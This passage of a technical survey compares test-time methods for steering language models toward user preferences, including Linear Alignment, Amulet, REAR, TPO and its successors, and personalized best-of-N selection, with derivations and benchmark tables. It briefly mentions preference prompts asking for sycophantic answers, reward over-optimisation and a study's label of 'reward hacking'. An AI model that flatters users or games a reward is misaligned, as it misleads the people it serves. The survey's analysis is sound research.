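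In DPO, the log-ratio between a model's probabilities after and before preference training acts as a reward. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) points out that contrastive decoding, an earlier technique that compares two models' log-probabilities, has the same form. In d, the preference text takes the place of the training. By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities were fully consistent, exp(d) would be the factor by which reading the answer raises the probability that the user had stated this preference. A stranger could therefore guess the preference from an answer with a high d. Such an answer may satisfy the user, or it may only make the request obvious.

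### Linear Alignment takes one step

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, treat the model's output for the next token as a vector z, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. They assume that the unknown reward changes in a straight line near z, with gradient g. If the output may move only a distance s, the best move is straight along the gradient:

z_new = z + s · g/‖g‖

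where ‖g‖ is the length of g. This is the closed-form update for ordinary straight-line distance. Computing g would normally require a reward model. Gao and colleagues replace it with the difference between the model's outputs with and without the preference. For every token, the decoder does the following:

1. It runs the model on the question alone and on the question with the preference.
2. It subtracts the first output from the second and divides the result by its length.
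3. It multiplies this direction by s, adds it to the output, and draws the token.

If the difference for two tokens is (0.3, −0.4), its length is 0.5 and its direction is (0.6, −0.8), so setting s = 3 changes the two numbers by 1.8 and −2.4. A difference of (0.003, −0.004) would produce the same change. The published method therefore makes an equally large change whether the preference barely affects the answer or determines it. In theory, the allowed distance from the original model determines s, but in practice Gao and colleagues set s by hand.

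The test of Linear Alignment used 536 questions, each with four user descriptions and one answer written for each. The model had to pick the answer that suited a given user. Linear Alignment raised accuracy from 66.1% to 77.2% for Mistral-7B and from 53.8% to 57.1% for Llama 2 7B. Mistral's accuracy rose until s reached about 3, then stayed roughly level up to 8.

The researchers also tested a general preference text about being accurate, safe and helpful, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the unprompted model. For Qwen-72B, the largest model tested, answers produced with the text alone won 16% of comparisons and lost 15%, while those produced with Linear Alignment won 32% and lost 14%. Amplifying the effect of the same kind of text lowered Mistral's score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, from 51.1 to 41.7, although most other scores changed by less than four points.

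### Amulet repeats the step

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, treat each token as a small online-learning problem. In online learning, an algorithm makes a series of decisions and receives feedback after each one. Amulet uses a version of follow-the-regularised-leader, which chooses whatever would have done best on all the feedback so far, minus a penalty for moving too far. Here each decision is a distribution over the next token. The first one, π₁, is the model's distribution with the preference in the prompt, and π_base is its distribution without it. In round t, the feedback for token v is

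u_t(v) = a · [log π_t(v) − log π_base(v)]

so tokens that the preference has already made more likely receive more credit. One penalty, with strength k, holds the distribution near π₁. Another, with strength 1/η, holds it near the previous round's. The best next distribution has an exact formula:

log π_{t+1}(v) = [η·(u₁(v) + … + u_t(v)) + kηt·log π₁(v) + log π_t(v)] / (kηt + 1) + constant

The default settings are a = k = 2, η = 10 and 60 iterations. After the last iteration, the decoder draws one token and repeats the process for the next.

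Every term in this formula is a combination of the same two log-probabilities, so the whole loop amounts to a single multiplication:

log π_final(v) = log π_base(v) + m · [log π₁(v) − log π_base(v)] + constant

With the default settings, m is about 4.5 after 20 iterations, 5.6 after 60 and 6.1 after 100. It never settles, because the feedback and the penalty have equal strength. With a = 1 and k = 2, it would settle at 2, the value that MATO's update approaches. The paper's convergence proof does not cover the defaults, because it requires 1 − ηk − η to lie between 0 and 1 and the defaults give −29. Choosing m directly would give the same distribution without a loop.

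The multiplier also explains what Zhang, Bai and colleagues found when they varied the number of iterations. Scores rose sharply over the first 20 iterations, most runs peaked between 40 and 80, and further iterations made the answers worse. They suspect the method overfits an imperfect estimate of the preference.

A large multiplier can also make junk tokens likely. Berdoz and colleagues exclude such tokens with a cut-off, but Amulet's published algorithm doesn't have one. If the preference raises an odd token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the others almost unchanged, a multiplier of m = 5.6 gives that token about 98% of the probability. In one of the Amulet paper's examples, where the preference is for a wordy answer about travel scams, Amulet's answer includes the non-word "unwavelmable".

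### How REAR splits the reward

REAR, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the same comparison to judge answers that the model has already written. The derivation assumes that the model behaves as if it were maximising a reward plus β times its own entropy. Without the preference, call this reward r₀. It covers how well an answer deals with the question. A model of this kind gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r₀/β), so

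β · log π(y|x) = r₀(y) − constant

With the preference in the prompt, the reward gains a second part, r_p, with a weight α that reflects how much the model cares about preferences:

β · log π(y|x,u) = r₀(y) + α·r_p(y) − another constant

Subtracting the first line from the second isolates the preference part:

α·r_p(y) = β · [log π(y|x,u) − log π(y|x)] + constant

REAR then replaces α with λ·α, where λ is chosen at test time:

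r₀(y) + λα·r_p(y) = β · [(1−λ)·log π(y|x) + λ·log π(y|x,u)] + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to the question, and multiplying all scores by β does not change their order. Dropping both leaves the score, a sum over the tokens of the answer:

S(y) = Σ [(1−λ)·log π(token | x) + λ·log π(token | x, u)]

where both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. With λ = 0, the score ignores the preference. With λ = 1, it is the log-probability under ordinary prompting, and larger values amplify the preference. In terms of the tilted distribution, raising λ from 1 to 20 has the same effect on the preference reward as dividing β by 20.

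r_p is defined as whatever remains after subtracting r₀, so the split itself reveals nothing about the model. Whether r_p matches what the user wants has to be tested empirically. If the model misinterprets the preference, REAR amplifies the error.

### Scoring two answers

Suppose the user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans, and the model has written two answers of three tokens each. The probabilities in this example are invented.

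| Answer | Token probabilities, question only | Token probabilities, with preference | Sum of logs, question only | Sum of logs, with preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hear live jazz" | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | −1.02 | −1.65 |
| "Eat Creole food" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | −2.41 | −2.00 |

With λ = 1, the jazz answer scores −1.65 and the food answer −2.00, so jazz still ranks higher even with the dislike stated. With λ = 2, the jazz answer scores (−1)·(−1.02) + 2·(−1.65) = −2.28 and the food answer −1.60, so food ranks higher. The order changes at λ ≈ 1.34. With λ = 20, the jazz answer scores −13.59 and the food answer 5.70.

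A useless third answer, "No jazz, then", might have a probability of 0.001 without the preference and 0.005 with it. With λ = 2 it scores −3.69 and comes last. With λ = 20 it scores 25.28 and wins easily, because its probability rose fivefold and a λ this large gives little weight to how unlikely it was to begin with. But it can win only if the model writes it, and a pool of 16 answers would include it about 8% of the time. A λ of 20 would probably ruin token-by-token decoding, but REAR can use it because the model has already written every candidate in the ordinary way, so most of them are sensible answers to the question.

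### Best-of-N and tree search

For best-of-N, REAR draws N answers with the preference in the prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Generating the answers already provides their log-probabilities with the preference. To get the log-probabilities without it, the system runs the model once over each finished answer, with the preference removed from the prompt. This pass processes all the answer's tokens in parallel and needs no second model.

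The other use is diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which applies the score while the answer is still growing:

1. Start several partial answers.
2. Write several continuations of each, up to the next line break.
3. Score all the partial answers with REAR.
4. Keep a set that combines high scores with variety, and repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete.
5. Return the answer with the highest score.

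Zhang, Wang and colleagues used four starting points and four continuations, which they treat as roughly equivalent to N = 16. The search can find answers that the model would seldom write in a single attempt. But the constants in the derivation are equal only for complete answers. A partial answer's score doesn't account for how well its continuation could satisfy the preference, so the search has a similar problem to the one ARGS has with unfinished text.

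### The comparison on Qwen2.5-7B

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their table also includes best-of-16 with the model as its own judge. This method asks the model whether each answer is a preferred one and scores the answer by how much more probable "Yes" is than "No". Each question in Multifaceted Bench comes with a detailed description of what the user wants and its own marking criteria. Ping-Pong tests whether a model can play a character over a conversation.

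| Test | Greedy | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Best-of-16, self-judged | Best-of-16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, written, preference stated | 67.0 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, multiple choice, preference implied | 71.5 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, written, preference implied | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
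| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

REAR has a clear lead when the preference is stated and the model writes its own answer. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two, so Amulet's gain of 1.5 points could be noise, while REAR's gains of 7.1 and 10.7 are probably real. The self-judged pool also has 16 answers to choose from but gains only 2.0, so most of REAR's improvement comes from its score rather than the size of the pool. REAR also beat Skywork, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, on three of four tasks when both selected from best-of-N pools.

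All the methods stay below 20 when the preference is only implied and the model has to write an answer. One would expect this if the model fails to infer the preference, because removing the hints from the prompt would then change little and d would contain almost no signal to amplify. Zhang, Bai and colleagues say Amulet is also limited in this way, since it gains little information from preference text that does not change the model's responses.

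GPT-4.1 judged the written answers, whereas the original PrefEval study used Claude 3 Sonnet, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. PrefEval also checks whether an answer acknowledges the preference, which may favor REAR even if the user is no more satisfied. An answer that opens with "Since you don't enjoy jazz" is far more probable with the preference than without it, so it has a high d. On the multiple-choice test, which needs no judge, Linear Alignment comes within a point of both versions of REAR. The Linear Alignment paper also reported its personal-preference results on multiple-choice questions, so the method may be better at choosing a suitable answer than at writing one.

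REAR's developers also ran the competing methods, using the Amulet team's code for both Amulet and Linear Alignment with the default settings. They tuned λ for REAR on some tasks. For example, tree search on the stated preferences scored 77.7 with the chosen λ = 3 and 76.3 with λ = 20. In a separate check, they chose λ on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. This selected the same value in seven of eight cases, and the eighth changed the score by 0.2 points. Tuning therefore explains little of REAR's lead over the methods left at their defaults, but Amulet might have done better on PrefEval with a smaller multiplier.

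### Longer conversations and a second model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran REAR on the long-conversation test described earlier. The table shows the written scores for stated preferences. Linear Alignment and Amulet ran out of memory on these longer inputs.

| Turns of unrelated chat | Greedy | Best-of-16, self-judged | Best-of-16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
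| 10 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

REAR more than doubles the score up to 20 turns, but its best result after five turns is less than half of greedy decoding's score with no chat in between. In the multiple-choice version, tree search with REAR gains 4 to 9 points at every length. The written scores probably fall because, as the preference loses influence over the model, fewer of the 16 answers respect it and the difference REAR uses to find them shrinks.

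REAR's advantage also holds on Llama 3.1 8B with λ = 20. On stated preferences, greedy decoding scored 74.6, best-of-16 with REAR 78.4 and tree search 86.4. The multiple-choice scores, in the same order, were 76.4, 79.5 and 82.1. The scores were closer together on Multifaceted Bench, at 73.5, 74.3 and 74.6. The baselines in this test were greedy decoding and self-judging, but not Linear Alignment or Amulet.

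### More preference, less helpfulness

PrefEval's separate checks made it possible to measure what λ trades away. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took the helpfulness check as one score and averaged the checks for violating and acknowledging the preference into another. As λ rose, the preference score went up and helpfulness went down. The total was therefore highest somewhere in between, usually near 20:

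| λ | Best-of-16, preference stated | Tree search, preference stated | Best-of-16, multiple choice | Tree search, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.9 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 76.4 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| 20 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| 50 | 71.4 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

The differences are small for such a wide range of λ. Dividing the score by λ does not change the ranking, and gives

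S(y)/λ = d(y) + (1/λ) · log π(y|x)

The question part has a weight of only 0.05 with λ = 20 and 0.02 with λ = 50. At either setting the ranking depends almost entirely on d, so the selected answer must be helpful mostly because the model wrote a helpful pool. The default of 20 therefore does not finely balance the two parts, and it might work less well with a much larger pool, which would contain more answers like "No jazz, then".

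Tree search is more sensitive to λ because it applies the score repeatedly and can build up an answer that the model would not have written in one pass. On the role-playing test, tree search did best with a λ of 1 (no amplification), while best-of-16 did best with 50.

The preference text also has to suit the task. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.6% with greedy decoding. Using best-of-16 with REAR, the model solved 82.6% when the preference text was a detailed instruction to work rigorously and check the result, 81.8% when it was a simple instruction to solve the problem step by step, and 74.8% when it was an instruction to be a creative fiction writer.

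All these experiments used models that underuse preferences. In Lu and colleagues' tests, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 often applied a preference where it did not fit. Amplifying the preference would presumably make this worse. A λ between 0 and 1 would reduce its influence, but the formula doesn't identify the situations where that is needed.

### Why Amulet's own results look better

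In its own paper, Amulet beats Linear Alignment in most settings, whereas the REAR comparison shows it barely ahead of greedy decoding. Zhang, Bai and colleagues combined four models, four sets of questions and four preferences, for 64 settings in total. They measured the answers with the instruction-following score of the reward model ArmoRM. Amulet had the highest average in 75% of the settings, Linear Alignment in 20% and the preference prompt alone in 2%. These are some of the scores, averaged over the four sets of questions:

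| Model | Preference | Prompt alone | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Creative | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Concise | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-7B | Creative | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2-7B | Verbose | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Amulet came first in every setting with Llama 3.1 8B but in only 56% of settings with Qwen2-7B, its weakest result, and the REAR comparison used a later Qwen model. When GPT-4o judged the answers, however, Amulet's beat Linear Alignment's 62% of the time on one question set, even with Qwen2-7B.

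The tasks probably matter more. Amulet's preference texts are instructions to make the answer creative, concise or even sycophantic "as much as possible". A method that exaggerates the preference's effect suits such instructions, and its answers will score well on a reward model that measures instruction-following. PrefEval's users want a useful recommendation that avoids something they dislike, and exaggerating the dislike does not make the recommendation more useful.

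## Revising the answer through written criticism

Scores and probability ratios can rank a model's answers, but they don't explain how to write a better one. Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) turns the ranking into written advice, which the model then follows in a new draft. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, presented the method at ICML. It requires only text access to the language model, plus a separate reward model. The procedure has five steps:

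1. Draw N answers to the prompt, score each with the reward model, and store the answers with their scores.
2. Take the best and worst answers in the store, and ask the language model to explain why one beat the other.
3. Ask it to turn the explanation into suggestions for improving the best answer.
4. Have it write N new answers that follow the suggestions, then score and store them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for D rounds, and return the highest-scoring answer in the store.

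With no rounds of revision, this is ordinary best-of-N. Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the suggestions a "textual gradient". The terms are an analogy with training, where the gradient of the loss determines how to change the weights, but TPO doesn't calculate any gradients.

The reward model outputs only scores, so the explanation in step 2 is the language model's guess at the reason for them. A wrong guess won't necessarily do lasting harm, because the reward model also scores the revisions, and TPO won't return one that scores below an earlier answer. To test whether comparing with a bad answer helps, Li and colleagues also ran a version that criticised only the best answer. This version improved scores less than TPO did from the second round on, and it added little for models that already had preference training.

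### One question from start to finish

One of the paper's examples is the question "How do you get water in the desert?" In the first batch, the highest-scoring answer described five methods: digging wells, collecting rain, finding springs or oases, desalinating seawater and catching fog in nets. The lowest-scoring answer was one sentence that recommended digging a hole and waiting for water to collect, or gathering morning dew.

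The model's explanation described the first answer as comprehensive and detailed and the second as oversimplified. It suggested adding real examples, discussing each method's limitations, offering more practical tips, and citing sources. The revised answer kept the five methods and gave each an example, such as Bedouin wells and fog nets in the Atacama Desert. It also added a passage on saving water that recommended water-efficient appliances, but it cited no sources and added almost nothing about limitations.

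Whether this is an improvement depends on who is asking. A stranded hiker cannot use a desalination plant or an efficient washing machine, and the rejected sentence at least suggests something to try. But the reward model scored the long answer higher, the explanation given was its detail, and the suggestions were to add more. No step checks the added facts. In another example, about animation software, the suggestions included adding prices, and the model added exact monthly fees without looking anything up.

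### Results on a 70-billion-parameter model

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a model trained to imitate example answers but not to follow preferences. Li and colleagues compared it with two preference-trained models: a DPO version they made using the same reward model that guided TPO, and Meta's Instruct version, which had far more training. The first TPO row gives results for two rounds with five answers per batch.

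| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| SFT with TPO | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| SFT with TPO, five rounds of 20 | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 |

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and a model's score is the rate at which a judge model prefers its answers to those from an early version of GPT-4. TPO raised this rate by about 26 points, to well above the Instruct model's. With a different reward model, TPO scored nearly the same, at 70.5.

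The two AlpacaEval columns suggest that much of the improvement comes from longer answers. Judge models tend to favor longer answers, so the length-controlled rate estimates how often an answer would win if it were as long as its opponent's. TPO raised the raw rate by 23.7 points but the length-controlled rate by only 5.2. Its lead over the DPO version shrinks from 17.4 points to 0.7 after the correction, and its lead of 5.6 points over Instruct becomes a deficit of 3.9. Some of the extra length may be useful, and the correction can remove credit for that too. But the Arena-Hard figures are raw win rates, so length probably raised them as well. The gain in mathematics is harder to explain by length, because each final answer is either right or wrong.

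TPO also helped models that already had preference training. For Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, the length-controlled rate rose from 45.7 to 53.4 and Arena-Hard from 53.8 to 72.2. For the Llama Instruct model, the length-controlled rate rose by only 2.2 points, while the raw rate rose by 13.6.

### Revising compared with sampling more

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare TPO's answers with those of best-of-N on prompts from three benchmarks. With two rounds of five answers each, TPO won an average of 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. According to their conference poster, TPO's win rate against best-of-60 was 59.3% on AlpacaEval 2, 53.5% on Arena-Hard and 59.7% on HH-RLHF. Each benchmark contributed at most 100 prompts, so the Arena-Hard result is hard to distinguish from a tie.

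The paper emphasises that TPO sampled only 15 answers, but TPO also generated two explanations and two sets of suggestions, for a total of 19 generations. The prompts for these four extra texts are also longer because they contain earlier answers. TPO still generated fewer texts than best-of-30, so revision probably produces answers that the model would seldom write at the first attempt. It is less certain how much better those answers are, because the win rates are not corrected for length.

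Each stage of TPO needs the output of the one before, whereas sixty independent answers can all be generated at once. The first batch is one stage, and every round adds three more: an explanation, a set of suggestions and a new batch. D rounds therefore require at least 1 + 3D generations in sequence, or seven for two rounds, even if every batch runs fully in parallel. The reward model also has to score each batch before the next stage can begin.

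More samples per batch can partly replace more rounds. After the rounds shown below, three settings reached similar reward scores on HH-RLHF:

| Setting | Answers sampled | All generations | Generations in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of 15 | 45 | 49 | 7 |
| Three rounds of 10 | 40 | 46 | 10 |
| Four rounds of 5 | 25 | 33 | 13 |

The first setting has the shortest wait, and the last needs the least computation. In all three, the user sees nothing until the reward model has scored the final batch, whereas an ordinary answer can appear as the model writes it.

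Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, timed TPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three answers per batch. An ordinary long answer took 8 seconds, two rounds of TPO took 90, and four took 148. They had removed a software library that speeds up generation, so a service that used it would be faster. But seven stages of 8 seconds each would still take 56 seconds.

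### Weaker models and unusual tastes

TPO depends on the model's ability to explain how two answers differ and act on its own advice. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score of new answers on HH-RLHF fell over successive rounds. These extra rounds waste time, but the final answer cannot score lower than the best of the first five, because the store still contains them.

The failure also seems to depend on the task. Wang and colleagues applied TPO to the same 8-billion-parameter model for translating literature from Chinese, using reward models trained for that task. Quality scores rose from 84.4 to 88.8 for translation into English and from 86.3 to 92.6 into Russian, but fell from 89.0 to 87.7 into German.

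For personal use, the larger limitation is that the reward models in Li and colleagues' experiments score answers by general taste. If a user would have liked the one-sentence answer about the desert, each round moves further from what they want. The prompts for criticism can include a style constraint, but a general reward model might still give the highest score to a revision that ignores it. A reward model fitted to the user would address this, as would asking the user to pick the best and worst answers, though few people would want to do that for every question. As with best-of-N, relying on a flawed reward can also lead to over-optimisation.

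### Combining several good answers

TPO suggests improvements to only one answer, although another candidate may have a clearer explanation or a better tone. The Textual Self-Attention Network (TSAN), which Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, presented at the AAAI conference, merges the strengths of several. Each round has four parts:

1. Take the four highest-scoring answers so far and have the model write an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses.
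2. Have it combine them into one new answer, guided by the analysis.
3. Have it criticise the combined answer and turn the criticism into instructions.
4. Have it write four revised versions, score them, and choose the top four answers for the next round.

TSAN's name refers to attention, the operation by which a language model weighs information from different tokens. TSAN does the weighing through a written comparison, without numerical weights. Part 3 takes two generations, so each round has five sequential stages, and three rounds need at least 16 stages including the first batch.

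Mo and colleagues compared TSAN with TPO on the same Llama SFT model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and on gpt-oss 20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They report the Llama results after three rounds and the gpt-oss results after five.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SFT | None | 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
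| Llama SFT | TPO | 20.2 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama SFT | TSAN | 17.1 | 18.6 | 8.4 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B | None | 70.3 | 61.6 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | TPO | 72.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | TSAN | 75.9 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 97.6 |

On Llama, neither method is clearly better. On gpt-oss, TSAN leads on all four measures, and its length-controlled rate rises about as much as its raw rate, so longer answers do not explain the gain. TSAN also raised the reward scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model on which TPO had failed. Mo and colleagues suggest that comparing concrete answers is easier for a small model than interpreting abstract criticism of its own output.

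Some of these results warrant caution. The uncompressed Llama model solved 61.8% of MATH-500 in Li and colleagues' test, while the 4-bit version solved 22.0% here. Compression to 4 bits rarely lowers accuracy that much, so the test conditions probably differed as well. With Qwen-3-Plus, a closed model, TSAN raised Arena-Hard 2 from 47.3 to 72.1 but lowered the length-controlled rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 65.1 to 57.6. The reward score on HH-RLHF also fell, from 2.47 to 1.96, which is hard to explain for a method that returns the highest-scoring of all its candidates.

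### Keeping the good parts

Rewriting a whole answer can spoil passages that were already good. Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC), the method of Wang and colleagues, tries to preserve them. It takes its name from a technique for controlling machines, which plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan, and then plans again. For long answers, it works as follows:

1. Write one complete answer, divide it into segments of about three sentences, and score each segment with a reward model.
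2. Store up to three segments that score above a threshold.
3. Write three new complete answers, using the stored segments as material.
4. Replace stored segments when better ones appear, repeat step 3 twice more, and return the complete answer with the highest score.

This takes ten answers in total but only four generations in sequence, because there are no written criticisms. It still took 108 seconds in the test, because the three answers in each set were not generated in parallel.

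In one translation example, two of three sentences scored well. The other said the hero had to resist as best he could, while the Chinese original says he is confident he can get away safely. The next version corrected this error. It also reworded one of the high-scoring sentences, so the model uses the stored segments as guidance but can still change them.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TMPC scored 94.6 for translation into English, compared with 88.8 for TPO and 91.0 for best-of-60. TPO was slightly ahead for Russian. On a set of short programming problems, TMPC solved 61% and TPO 48%, but the tests that guided the revisions also graded the final programs. That is close to oracle selection, where a method chooses answers using the evaluation measure itself. Few users could supply such tests for an email or a recipe. Scoring by segment may also miss preferences about the whole answer, such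 as how long it should be.

### A critic that reads the user's own writing

*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents PerFine, which uses written criticism to adapt text to an individual user. The task is to produce the review a particular person would write of a business, book or product, given their star rating. The system retrieves up to four of the user's earlier reviews and up to four reviews of the same item by other people. A critic model compares the draft with the user's reviews for tone, vocabulary and sentence structure, and with the other reviews for content. The generator then revises the draft, for five rounds in total. In the "knockout" version, the critic also compares each new draft with the previous one and keeps whichever seems more like the user.

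Llama 3.1 8B wrote the reviews, and Qwen2.5-14B criticised them. A third model then scored how well each result matched the user's actual review in content and style, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data | First draft | Five rounds of revision | Five rounds with knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.544 |
| Goodreads | 0.534 | 0.565 | 0.585 |
| Amazon | 0.525 | 0.558 | 0.588 |

Revision alone helps, but on Yelp most of the gain comes from discarding revisions that made the draft worse. Maram and colleagues did not test having the critic choose among six independent drafts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of criticism from the benefit of having more drafts to choose from. The gains levelled off after three to five rounds.

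A better critic helped more than extra rounds. On Yelp, the score was 0.521 when the 8-billion-parameter generator criticised its own drafts and 0.590 when GPT-5 mini was the critic. Even self-criticism improved on the first draft, perhaps because real samples of the user's writing give a small model something definite to compare its draft with. On 27 email-writing tasks, the score rose only from 0.450 to 0.470. Human raters did not judge any of these results.

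### Knowing what to change

Models are much better at fixing faults they are told about than at finding those faults themselves. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. When models had to find their own faults over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points, to 31.3%. When models were told which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 79.7 points, to 98.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 28.7 points with the same kind of help. The feedback came from the checklist that was also used to grade the answers, so the high scores show that strong models can follow precise corrections, not that they have better judgement.

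Matters of taste may be especially hard for a model to judge alone. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that when people and models were asked to reconsider their first responses on a subjective film-rating task, human performance improved by 17.8% on average, while every model got worse, by between 5.1% and 29.2%. Revising an answer is a different task from rating a film, but both require a judgement that the model cannot check against a fact.

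It therefore makes sense to get criticism from the user where possible, and to reuse it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) turns the comments people leave on documents into lists of criteria for later revisions. These criteria helped models revise more effectively, although some of the comments in the test were synthetic. In *iRULER* (2026), users write the criteria themselves. Participants often noticed flaws in their criteria only after seeing them applied to a text, and then made them more precise. Similarly, a user may realize they want a shorter answer about the desert only after reading the long one.

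## Choosing answers for one user from that user's history

If a user has already written hundreds of headlines or reviews, a system can infer their taste from these and choose answers without asking for criticism. Two 2026 studies tried this with best-of-N, *Test-Time Personalization* (Linhai Zhang and Yulan He, May) and *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September). Both found that a small frozen model's samples usually include one much closer to what the user wrote than a typical sample is, but that ordinary reward models fail to pick it out.

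### How much better the best sample is

The two studies measure this with oracle selection, which scores every candidate with the evaluation measure and keeps the best. Here the measure is ROUGE overlap with the reference, usually the text the user wrote. A real system doesn't have that text, so it can't select this way, but the oracle's score is an upper limit for any selector. The headroom is the gap between the scores of an ordinary sample and the oracle's choice. In one of Zhang and He's main tests, a random choice scored 0.376, a reward model's choice 0.531 and the oracle's choice 0.594. The reward model therefore achieved 0.155 of the 0.218 headroom, or 71%.

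Zhang and He used five writing tasks: news headlines and paper titles from LaMP, and abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts from LongLaMP. For each item, they gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B three to five similar texts from the user's history and had it write 30 candidates. They set the temperature to 1.5 or 1.7, which flattens the next-token probabilities and makes the candidates more varied. Removing duplicates left about 25 headlines or 17 titles per item. On headlines, a randomly chosen candidate scored 0.129, while the oracle's choice scored 0.181 with 5 candidates and 0.230 with 30.

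Ma, Zhang and Zhao sampled up to 64 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on nine data sets. Three come from LaMP, three from LaMP-QA (questions that people posted on Stack Exchange) and three from XRec (explanations of why a product or business would suit a user). They used four general-purpose reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, given the user's profile, to choose among the answers. With 64 candidates, the best of the four captured 23% of the headroom on Amazon recommendations and 11% or less on the other eight data sets. On two of the three LaMP-QA sets, its choice was slightly worse than an ordinary sample.

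These shares somewhat understate how good the reward models are. If a researcher titled a paper "An evolutionary approach to timing driven FPGA placement", the oracle picks the sample that shares the most words with that title, even if the researcher would have been equally happy with another. Some of the headroom therefore comes from chance word overlap, which no knowledge of the user could predict. But reward models trained for these tasks capture much more than 23% of the headroom, so a good part of it is predictable.

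### Flat scores and backward rankings

Zhang and He trained reward models for these tasks. They had the language model write candidates for items in each user's history, and scored each candidate by the average of its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L against the user's text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned to predict the scores without access to that text. They trained one reward model on all users' data and a separate version for each user.

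On paper titles, the pooled model chose no better than chance. To find out why, the researchers calculated, for each title, the correlation between the model's predictions and the candidates' ROUGE scores. The correlation was negative for 46% of titles, meaning the model tended to rank those candidates backwards. The paper calls this reward hacking, but a scorer that guessed at random would also have a negative correlation about half the time. The 46% is mostly evidence that the pooled model had learned very little about which title was better. The model also could not adapt to the user, because its input was only the task, the abstract and the candidate.

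The per-user models did better on average, with a mean correlation of 0.37 on titles compared with 0.24 for the pooled model, but they failed for some users. On product reviews, 5 of 20 users had a correlation below 0.1, while none did under the pooled model, so the per-user models chose worse reviews overall. Zhang and He call this failure for some users "user-level collapse", because the reward model gives nearly the same score to every candidate.

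On headlines, collapse occurred for 33% of users in the half whose candidates had less varied ROUGE scores, compared with 7% in the other half. If every score is close to 0.15, a model trained to minimise squared error can do well by always predicting 0.15. Similar scores cannot be the only cause, though, because on Reddit posts the rate was 25% in both halves.

### Predicting the gain from the correlations

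Zhang and He combine both failures in a scaling law, a formula for how the average score grows with the number of candidates:

score with N candidates ≈ μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here μ is the average score of a single sample, σ is the spread of the scores, and c is a constant. The oracle has an effective correlation ρ of 1. For a reward model,

ρ = (1 − α) · [(1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · |ρ₋|]

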